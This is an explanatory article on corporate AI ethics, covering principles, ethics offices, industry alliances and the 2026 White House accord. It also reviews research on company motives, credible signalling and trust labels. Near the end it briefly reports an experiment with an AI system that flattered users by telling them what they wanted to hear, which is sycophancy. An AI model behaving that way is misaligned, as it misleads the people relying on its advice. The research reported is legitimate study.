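# Corporate and industry AI ethics initiatives: why companies adopt them and what they achieve

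## Forms of corporate AI ethics, 2016 to 2026

Corporate AI ethics is the set of principles, internal offices, alliances and public promises that companies use to try to govern their own work on artificial intelligence where no law requires them to. It took shape around 2016, when companies were already using machine learning to rank job applicants, recognise faces and score borrowers, and few countries had a law written for such systems. In 2026 the term also covers promises about AI models that can break into computer networks.

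### Basic terms

Companies usually call these efforts responsible AI. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021), a study of 24 firms with their own AI expertise, uses the term to mean AI that is fair, explainable, safe, private and accountable, and that benefits humanity. The term does not specify how to achieve this goal, so a company may pursue it by changing how it trains a model or by publishing a web page.

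Most corporate AI ethics work rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make. These promises can still have legal consequences. In the United States, a company that tells customers one thing about a product and does another can face a claim of deception under consumer protection law, even if it didn't have to say anything. But the company chooses the wording and can usually withdraw the promise.

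Self-regulation means that companies, alone or as an industry, write rules and apply them to themselves. It goes further than a promise because it needs some way to check compliance, such as a review board inside the firm or an auditor paid by the industry. The American example that AI companies cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which sets and enforces rules for them. But FINRA is a hybrid of self-regulation and government regulation, because the law requires most brokerage firms to join it and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

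An industry that polices itself has a free-rider problem, because a firm can benefit from the reputation or safety that others pay for without contributing. Suppose ten developers agree to spend heavily on testing, and nine do. If the public judges the industry as a whole, the tenth gets most of the reputational benefit without spending the money. Each of the nine has the same incentive to stop spending, and one bad accident at the tenth firm may damage their reputations as well. A company that acts alone has a milder version of the problem, since customers can at least try to tell it apart from its rivals.

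### Five forms

Corporate AI ethics efforts of the past decade take five forms, which differ mainly in who writes the rules and who can notice a breach.

The simplest form is a list of principles on a company's own website. Google published its AI principles in June 2018. In the version de Laat recorded, Google ruled out unfair bias, promised relevant explanations, and covered safety, security, privacy and accountability. It also said it would not pursue certain kinds of AI, including AI that injures people and AI for illegitimate surveillance. Such a list takes little effort to write, and the company itself decides how to interpret it.

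An internal ethics office or review board gives staff the job of applying a company's AI principles. Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019, a year after adopting its principles, to write company-wide rules and review sensitive uses of its technology. That order seems to be the usual one. De Laat, drawing on a report by Ronald Sandler and John Basl for the consultancy Accenture, describes companies as generally adopting an ethics code first and then setting up an advisory group or council. The staff of an internal office can see a product long before outsiders do, but they work for the company whose products they review.

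The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, is an alliance that works on benchmarks and best practices. Its early corporate members were Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but any organisation may apply, including charities and universities. Applicants must sign a declaration that they will "endeavor to uphold" the Partnership's tenets and promote accountability for putting them into practice. The word "endeavor" makes this a weak commitment, and members can leave. De Laat found that Deutsche Telekom, Salesforce, Health Catalyst and Element AI appeared to have left by early 2021.

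Rival companies have also set up joint bodies. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the Forum's aims include finding best practices for developing and releasing such models, and making independent, standardised safety evaluations possible. Competitors know things about these systems that a charity or a university does not, but antitrust law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Ee and O'Brien thought White House support for sharing safety information might ease companies' worries about antitrust.

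The fifth form is a promise made to a government. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills one page and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. The title is misleading: Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, by the account of Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies are to do the following:

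- monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended
- give the staff who oversee the models enough power to act
- submit to assessment by third parties
- have an independent committee of the board review internal progress reports

The White House announced no means of enforcement. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Unlike a statement on a web page, a promise of this kind is made to particular officials, who may remember it and can propose a law if they feel cheated.

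### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Form | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Mixed alliance | Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft |
| 2018 | Wave of company principles | Published principles | Google, Microsoft, SAP, Sony, Telefónica and others |
| 2019 | Office of Responsible AI | Internal office | Microsoft |
| June 2023 | AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum | Mixed alliance | Companies alongside governments, universities and charities |
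| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Promise to a government | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Body run by competitors | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Promise to governments | 16 companies from several continents |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promise to a government | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
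| Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Body run by competitors | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

The initiatives came in clusters, and the later clusters followed public alarm. The alliances and promises of 2023 came within a year of the release of ChatGPT, which introduced generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) to a mass audience. At Seoul the next year, companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. The 2026 accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

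Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both White House documents. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not on the 2026 list, and Nvidia and xAI are only on the 2026 list.

The planned standards body in the last row of the table began with a proposal in July 2026. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier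 AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The planned body therefore copies FINRA's structure but has no public supervisor above it. It would set standards for testing, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but its founders have not said how it would enforce them.

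### What the principles contain

Company principles look much alike when one reads them side by side. De Laat compared the wording of 19 companies that had issued their own:

| Principle | Companies naming it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Fairness, justice | 19 |
| Transparency, explainability | 18 |
| Security, safety | 17 |
| Privacy | 13 |
| Responsibility, accountability | 13 |

Sixteen of the 19 added something broader, such as human control over AI, respect for human rights or benefit to society. The five headings also match five of the seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" that an expert group drew up for the European Commission.

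The numbers overstate how much companies agree, because companies use the same heading for different things. Under accountability, for example, Deutsche Telekom's guidelines referred to auditability, Accenture to liability, and Samsung to social and ethical responsibility. Auditability means keeping records that others can inspect, and liability means that someone pays when things go wrong, but a company can profess social responsibility without committing to either.

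The term "transparency" has the same problem. De Laat lists several things it might refer to, and they differ widely. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans could explain in general how the model produces its predictions. It could tell a rejected applicant which features counted most in her case, perhaps her income and a missed payment. Or it could give her a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as that she would have got the loan if her income had been $4,000 higher. Only the counterfactual gives her something definite to aim at, but a bank that offered only the general explanation could still call its system transparent.

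Different readings of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 of the first group and 50 of the second would repay. One reasonable idea of fairness is that the model should make no errors about anyone in either group, so it should approve exactly those 80 and 50. Another is that both groups should have equal approval rates. If the bank keeps the total at 130 loans, it must then approve 65 from each group, which means turning away at least 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lending to at least 15 in group B who will not. No model can satisfy both ideas here. A promise of "no unfair bias" doesn't specify which one applies, so the bank's managers can pick either and keep their word.

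Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid because the principles have to cover very different uses of AI. Google needs one set for search engines, drones and self-driving cars, while Philips writes with medical equipment in mind. De Laat observes that the principles still make technical demands, since a company has to change its machine learning methods to achieve fairness, transparency, security and privacy. But outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken a promise that can mean so many things.

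The promises of late 2026 are easier to check, at least in part. In December the signatories of the White House accord accepted a set of deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies will also only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The subject has also changed. The new controls are meant to stop models from getting into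 computer systems in unexpected ways, and Duball's account of the accord does not mention bias or privacy.

### Possible motives

Any of these efforts could have several motives, and a company may act on more than one. Managers and researchers may sincerely fear that their products will hurt people. A company may want customers to trust what it sells. Basu reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the day of the accord, "Safety is how trust is earned." A company may also want to protect its public image. Critics call it ethics washing when a company displays concern for ethics to gain the benefits without changing its conduct. Some companies may hope to keep legislators from acting. Competitors sometimes suspect that companies want to control who gets to compete. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant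 American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported.

### Heading off a law and federal preemption

Heading off a law means acting voluntarily so that legislators pass no law, or pass a later or weaker one. The company tries to persuade them by pointing to its own programme and arguing that a statute would add little. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Ee and O'Brien left open whether these would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

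Federal preemption is the legal doctrine by which a US federal law overrides state laws. It requires Congress to have passed a law, whereas when a company heads off legislation, there may be no law at all. People probably confuse preemption with heading off legislation because a company that dislikes state regulation may welcome either.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, shows the difference between heading off a law and overriding one. If developers had persuaded the legislature that their own safety policies were enough, the bill would have failed or shrunk. Now that the act is in force, no voluntary programme can remove it, and the White House accord cannot override it because the accord is not a statute. Congress could override it, and Duball notes that Congress has already tried to preempt state AI rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026)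 argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the act will matter well beyond the state.

However, a federal law need not preempt state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. A developer that opposes such a bill has reason to try to prevent it from passing, and would still have to comply with California's act if the bill became law.

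## How researchers infer a company's motives

A developer that tightens its safety policy while Congress debates a bill may be trying to stop the bill. It may also be worried about its models or about losing customers. Knowing the motive would help outsiders predict whether the stricter policy will last, because a company that only wants to avoid a law can drop it once the bill fails. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so researchers have had to infer them from documents, interviews, companies' reactions to proposed laws, and the powers companies give their ethics offices.

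### Why motives are hard to establish

Because one action can serve several purposes, researchers cannot tell from the action alone why a company took it. If a company hires an auditor to test its recruitment software for bias, the audit may reassure employers who are thinking of buying the software, give the press office something to show reporters, help lobbyists argue that a new law is unnecessary, and protect job applicants.

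Companies also tend to state only the motives that flatter them. The software company SAP wrote in 2018 that its AI principles served "to help the world run better and improve people's lives". Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, find it hard to explain such documents without some real concern for society. SAP's sentence seems to be weak evidence of that concern, because a company without it could have written the same sentence just as easily.

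Researchers also have to ask whose motive they are inferring. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics inside technology companies. Colleagues mostly welcomed the workers' stated goals, but problems that might have delayed a launch were at risk of going unaddressed, and some of the workers took considerable personal risks by speaking out. When an ethics worker wants to delay a product and a manager wants to ship it, the company's behaviour depends on which of them wins. In their 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues add that even the people who draft an ethics document may not be clear about their own motives.

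### Reading the documents

The best-known list of motives comes from Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* They examined 88 AI ethics documents published between 2016 and July 2019, of which companies had written 20. The rest came from governments and non-profit bodies, so the list covers countries as well as firms. It has six motives in three pairs:

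| Pair | Motive | What the organisation wants |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Social responsibility | To promote social benefits and reduce the risk of harm |
| Goals | Competitive advantage | To gain an economic or political advantage over others |
| Strategies | Strategic planning | To guide planning or change inside the organisation |
| Strategies | Strategic intervention | To change its surroundings, including the law |
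| Signals | Signalling social responsibility | To appear to promote benefits and reduce harm, whether or not it does |
| Signals | Signalling leadership | To appear to be a leader in AI, whether or not it is one |

A strategy or a signal can serve either kind of goal. A company might try to influence a law to make money, or because its managers think the law would do harm. It might advertise its good conduct partly in the hope that other companies will copy it. The 2022 chapter therefore rejects a simple division of ethics documents into sincere and disingenuous ones.

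The list separates some motives better than others. Heading off a law clearly counts as strategic intervention. But winning customers' trust and protecting public image both count as signalling social responsibility, which according to Schiff and colleagues can set a product apart as trustworthy and reduce the risk of a boycott. Anyone who wants to tell these two motives apart needs narrower categories.

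Researchers can list possible motives without knowing which one applies. In its short 2018 book *The Future Computed*, Microsoft suggested that AI needed to mature before anyone could write rules for it, and that this would take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades. Schiff and colleagues cite the book as an example of strategic intervention. The passage is equally consistent with a wish to delay regulation and an honest belief that early rules would be bad. The researchers concede that they "lack a systematic method for inferring motivations".

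Thilo Hagendorff wrote in 2020 that organisations mainly use ethical considerations for public relations, citing a 2017 book by Paula Boddington. But as the 2022 chapter points out, Boddington had only warned of "a danger" that ethics codes might serve that purpose.

Documents also leave out much of what researchers want to know. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) reviews 47 AI ethics guidelines, which focus much more on how algorithms make decisions than on how businesses do. Yet motives probably show most clearly in business decisions, such as whether to postpone a launch or which team to cut.

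Schiff and colleagues suggest some signs that a document's authors are serious, including specific recommendations, plans for follow-up and detailed engagement with the law. Engagement with the law is a weak sign, since a company that hoped to weaken a law would also engage with it in detail. They also suggest that an organisation is less likely to be engaged in "pure signaling" if it accepts burdensome inspection by independent outsiders. This is a better sign, because inspection is most dangerous to a company with something to hide.

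### Asking insiders

People who work on responsible AI have to persuade managers to pay for it, and they learn which arguments succeed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found four things that practitioners thought could win more support from teams and managers:

- making the work easier to do
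- pointing to long-term profit and reputation
- showing that customers want it
- pointing to existing or expected regulation

Many practitioners said that one of their main ways of convincing leaders was to argue that AI ethics work is profitable in the long term, largely because it builds customer trust, strengthens the brand and lowers the risk of legal or regulatory trouble. Outsiders attribute almost exactly these purposes to corporate AI ethics.

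This is better evidence than a mission statement, because the practitioners had no reason to choose arguments that didn't work. But it shows what persuades managers, not necessarily what they want. A director who worries about harm may still ask for a business case because she has to defend the budget to her own boss. The practitioner making that case may also privately care about something else. So such interviews could overstate commercial motives. The choice of argument may also affect the work itself. In several studies cited by Deng and colleagues, researchers warn that relying too heavily on profit can reduce responsible AI to a branding exercise.

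Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in the summer of 2023 for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asking what had led those companies to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 named publicity, specifically the fear of bad press, as a major factor, and 13 mentioned customers. The hope of good press hardly mattered, except at one organisation that wanted to live up to an ethics award. But only four of the 16 were managers or executives, so most of the evidence comes from people who watched or advised those who set the budget.

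Neither study provides much information about the companies that made the promises of 2026. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have yet to properly study frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which is no reason to reject their findings but may affect how they interpret technology companies' motives.

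### Watching the reaction to a proposed law

A company commits itself to little by endorsing "transparency" if nobody has defined the term. In *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024), Evers studied what happens when a government does define it. She compared documents that the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published between 2017 and June 2023 to see whether the three used the same words and meant the same things by them.

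Before the Commission announced in 2020 that it planned a binding law, it and the two companies seemed largely to agree. All three endorsed fairness and transparency in some form and treated unfairness mainly as a technical fault that engineers could fix. They quietly differed only on voluntary rules, which the Commission regarded as a step towards law and the companies regarded as sufficient.

The Commission then proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the companies became much more specific:

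| Subject | The Commission's proposal | The companies' response |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Regulators could demand full access to training data and, in some cases, source code | Google and Microsoft objected on grounds of security, data protection and trade secrets |
| Fairness | Data for high-risk systems had to be "free of errors and complete" | Google called this technically infeasible, and Microsoft called it unworkable in some scenarios |

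Both companies accepted that regulation should be stricter for riskier systems, but they wanted the law to specify results and let them choose the methods. Microsoft, for instance, proposed requiring high-risk systems to serve the relevant demographic groups about equally well.

Evers concludes that the prospect of a binding law pushed the companies to reveal their "genuine policy preferences". This is plausible, and studying their objections is useful because objecting to a particular clause commits a company more than praising a principle does. But an objection can be correct even if it serves the company's interests. Microsoft argued that people make mistakes when they report information about themselves and that nobody can detect all of those mistakes, which is true of any large dataset about people. The companies may also have become specific simply because the Commission had given them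 specific clauses to comment on. And a company that disliked a clause in 2021 did not necessarily write its principles in 2018 to prevent it.

Evers acknowledges that the study covers only two companies, that a single researcher chose and interpreted the passages, and that the study can't show that the proposed law caused the change.

### Judging an ethics office by its power

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, avoid having to infer motives by judging ethics washing on a company's conduct alone, which outsiders can observe. They apply this standard to the offices that companies commonly advertise as making their AI ethical, and ask when such an office is merely symbolic.

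Their answer is that an office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power within the organisation. Borrowing from a 1971 theory of how departments gain influence, they set three conditions, all of which the office must meet to some degree:

1. It copes with uncertainties that matter to the rest of the company, such as how a new product will affect the public.
2. The company can't easily replace it, because its staff have expertise that is hard to find elsewhere.
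3. It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to advise on hard questions under its AI principles, and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. If the council had survived, its unpaid outside members would have met four times a year. Google's developers would have been free to ignore their advice, so even thoughtful and well-intentioned members would have made little difference.

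To apply the test, an investigator would ask whether the office can refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, whether departments follow its rules, how its budget and staff compare with those of the developers, and whether the company can fire its members. Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer serious questions about them, so a failure to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. They allow that this evidence can mislead, because a conscientious company might stay silent if its legal department is cautious.

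A company can still be open to the charge even if its office passes the test. The office may have too few staff for a large firm, it may waive its rules when a deadline is near, or wrongdoers may take control of it and use it to hide misconduct.

The condition of centrality is hard to meet, because closing an office that delays risky products would often speed a company up, unless somebody else objected. Biddle and colleagues accept that such an office needs pressure behind it from the public and the market, from governments, or from powerful people such as investors or staff who are hard to replace. An ethics office may therefore be powerful because the company is afraid of its customers or of regulators. The office's power shows that it changes what the company does, which is perhaps more important to know, but it doesn't show why the company allows this.

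### What each motive predicts

Researchers can also work out what a company would do if it had a given motive, then check whether the company does it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) offers a precedent by using the incentives of reputation, regulation and usefulness to suggest which kinds of safety research companies might favour. It leaves out companies' values because it was unclear how concern about large-scale risks would affect the choice of research.

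The predictions below are the author's own inference, and none of the researchers above tested them in this form.

| Motive | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning customers' trust | Effort goes into things that buyers can check | Most of the effort goes where buyers can't see it |
| Protecting public image | Action comes soon after scandals | The timing has no relation to bad press |
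| Heading off a law | Effort rises and falls with the legislative threat | Effort holds steady after a bill dies |
| Sincere concern | Costly effort persists when nobody outside can see it | The company cuts the work once attention moves on |

These tests may not separate the motives clearly, because scandals and bills often arrive together. If a newspaper exposes a biased recruitment tool, legislators may propose a bill within weeks and buyers may start asking questions, so an ethics office created then would fit three of the four motives. Concern for public image may also be hard to distinguish from fear of lawsuits. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed said that bad press makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could bring embarrassing documents to light.

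Sincere employees also use scandals to make their case. Six of the 16 interviewees said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures to show colleagues. A programme that begins a week after a rival's scandal may therefore exist because an employee had already been asking for it for two years.

A company preparing to obey a law can behave much like one trying to prevent it. Deng and colleagues report that expecting regulation is enough to lead companies to write internal policies and create specialist jobs. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, describe an auditing business that grew quickly because companies expected new rules. Whichever the motive, effort rises with the legislative threat and may fall if the bill fails. A company's statements to legislators are more revealing, because only a company that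 wants to prevent the law has reason to cite its own programme as grounds for rejecting it.

The test for sincere concern is probably the hardest to carry out. Researchers can't easily measure work that outsiders never see, and even hidden work may have selfish motives. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees described a company that worked on responsible AI but kept quiet about it for fear of criticism. A company that fears bad press has a selfish reason to fix its faults before a reporter finds them. Some safety research also makes a product more useful, so it may pay for itself. Stopping the work doesn't prove that the concern was false either, because a start-up that is running out of money may cut work its founders believe in.

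## Winning the trust of customers

Some buyers will pay more for an AI product if they trust that the vendor made it carefully, and some won't buy one without that trust. This gives companies a commercial reason to take up responsible AI. Schiff and colleagues list this motive together with protecting public image, but the audiences differ. A hospital choosing diagnostic software wants to know whether the software is safe for patients, and may not care about the vendor's press coverage.

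### Why careful vendors need a signal

An employer that buys recruitment software can see whom the software shortlists, but it never meets the good applicants the software rejected. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers can't judge even after using a product. An expert with access to the software could still test for this fault, but outsiders can't identify some other qualities without inside information. *AI Certification* (2021) calls these "Potemkin attributes". One example might be whether the vendor had permission to use the CVs it trained its model on.

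When buyers can't judge quality, good products may not sell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the economist George Akerlof's 1970 example of used cars, in which a buyer who can't trust the seller's description may refuse a car that is in good condition.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose buyers would pay 300 for software from a vendor they knew to be careful and 200 from a careless one. Half the vendors are careful, which costs them an extra 50. Buyers who can't tell the vendors apart will pay about 250 to either. A careful vendor can then save 50 by cutting its testing, without lowering its price. As more vendors do this, buyers lower their offers towards 200, and the remaining careful vendors earn less than their careless rivals.

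### What makes a signal credible

A careful vendor can escape this trap with a credible signal, an act that shows outsiders it is careful because a careless vendor would find it too costly to copy. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains, employers can use education to pick out able workers only if getting an education costs less able workers sufficiently more. For an AI vendor, the condition is:

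cost to a careful vendor < price premium < cost to a careless vendor

In the example the premium is 100, the difference between 300 and 200. Suppose an audit costs a careful vendor 40 and a careless one 150, because the careless one would have to repair its product to pass. A page of ethics principles costs 1 for either vendor. The table also includes a lenient audit, which a careless vendor can pass for 60.

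| Illustrative signal | Careful vendor's gain | Careless vendor's gain | Who uses it | Informs buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audit | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 150 = −50 | Careful vendors only | Yes |
| Lenient audit | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | Both | No |
| Principles page | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 1 = 99 | Both | No |

These gains depend on buyers believing the signal. Buyers are right to trust the strict audit, since only careful vendors buy it. The audit also makes being careful worthwhile, because the extra care at 50 and the audit at 40 together cost less than the premium. Buyers soon notice that every vendor has a principles page and go back to paying 250.

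*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, counts an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as deception similar to greenwashing. A principles page could still become a useful signal to customers if careless vendors expected to lose lawsuits over theirs.

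### What business buyers can ask for

A bank or hospital can make demands of a vendor before signing a contract, and may begin with a procurement questionnaire about training data, security and tests for bias. Careless vendors can fill it in about as easily as careful ones, so the answers are weak evidence unless the buyer checks them or writes them into the contract, where a false answer could give the buyer grounds for a legal claim.

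The buyer may also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. The vendor pays a certification body to check that it has suitable policies, assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic both announced that they had been certified within about a year of its publication. But the standard covers the organisation's management, so a company can meet it and still sell an inaccurate model.

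A contractual indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses, for example if someone sues over what the product does. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements, as long as the customers had used the built-in safeguards. An indemnity can be good evidence that a vendor is careful, because the promise costs a careless vendor more. Suppose a claim costs 2,000 and has a 2% chance of happening to a careful vendor and a 10% chance of happening to a careless one. The promise then costs them 40 and 200 on average. If customers will pay 100 extra for it, only the careful vendor gains by offering it. However, a start-up that expects to go bankrupt before anyone sues can make the same promise cheaply, and a careful small firm may be unable to afford even one claim.

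The judgments below come from applying the model, not from measured costs.

| Offering | Does it cost a careless vendor more? | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principles page | Hardly | Almost nothing |
| Questionnaire answers | Only if the buyer checks them or puts them in the contract | Depends on the checking |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, if the auditor is strict | How the vendor manages AI |
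| Independent test of the product | Yes, because the vendor must repair its faults or let buyers see them | Whether the product has the faults tested for |
| Indemnity | Yes, because it should expect more claims | How confident the vendor is about the losses covered, if it can pay |

Strict auditing may be hard to find. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already relied on AI. Ten raised the problem of needing "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, and interviewees felt that even a site visit could not fully confirm it. They also described staff bonuses that depended on gaining certificates, and auditors who discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve the companies that pay them.

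This kind of pressure makes strict audits lenient. McCormack and colleagues also cite research in which some clients stopped accepting a certificate for ISO 27001, an older information security standard, and asked for several certificates instead, as would be expected if a certificate had become too easy to get. However, the interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks. Much of what they said about audits also concerned ISO 27001, so auditors may treat the newer AI standard differently.

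### What labels do to consumers

Someone choosing a smart fridge may see a statement of principles, a slogan or a label on the box, but she can't send the manufacturer a questionnaire or negotiate an indemnity.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) is the closest to an experimental test of an ethics statement. In the study, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. Using the word "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios, although it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Since everyone read guidelines, the experiment can't show whether publishing a statement is better than publishing nothing.

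Labels have produced larger effects, at least on what people say they would do. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with fictional AI systems, such as one that decides which job applicants get an interview. Participants rated their intention to use the system from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Sample | Effect of the label on intention to use |
|---|---|---|
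| First | 128 people, recruited through social media and direct messages | 1.10 points higher |
| Second | 232 people, recruited the same way | 2.21 points higher with a simple label, 2.46 with one listing seven requirements |
| Third | 846 people, chosen to resemble the UK population | 4.04 with the label, 3.40 without |

The gap was smallest in the largest and most representative sample, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Even this figure may overstate the label's benefit. The comparison group in the third experiment read that the system "has not received a certification label", which few real products announce, so some of the gap may be a penalty for the missing label.

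The third experiment also tested whether seeing a labelled system changes how people rate an unlabelled rival. People who had already rated a labelled system rated their intention to use an unlabelled one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had seen no label. This fits the signalling model, in which buyers who know that careful vendors get certified start to distrust vendors without certification.

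Participants in another experiment were less suspicious. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. A greener light raised trust, intention to use and the extra amount people said they would pay, but not their opinion of the brand. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, much as the buyers in the example offer everyone 250. Advertising slogans, which any vendor can write, had no effect on trust. But each participant saw every colour in turn, which probably drew attention to the label, and the purchases were hypothetical.

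Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals for verified systems, but understood those seals least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to a financial adviser. Participants got either a human adviser or one of three AI advisers: one with no quality assurance, one certified by the German inspection body TÜV, or one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Trust in the AI advisers averaged 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, in that order, and the sums invested averaged about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000. The differences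 in trust and in sums invested were not statistically significant.

The conflicting results may come partly from how much researchers explained to participants. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system against European criteria, whereas Tausch and colleagues suspect that many of their participants did not understand what a formal proof was. The stakes may also matter, though the evidence on this conflicts too. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels had more effect when the stakes were high, while de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between job applications and music recommendations.

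Warnings also seem to have little effect on people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that told them what they wanted to hear. Labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects lowered moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.15, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

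### When buyers spend real money

In most of these experiments, participants said what they would do, but Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, paid 610 participants according to their choices. Participants could earn more coins by letting an AI assistant use their personal data to pick products for them, but the data might leak to an algorithm that would then charge them a higher price. In a neutral version, a lottery imposed the same cost without any leak.

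When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same share as in the neutral version. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the share who used it was 56% in the neutral version, 42% when data about their preferences might leak, and 34% when data such as age and income might leak. A vendor with good security could therefore lose customers by not telling them how likely a leak is.

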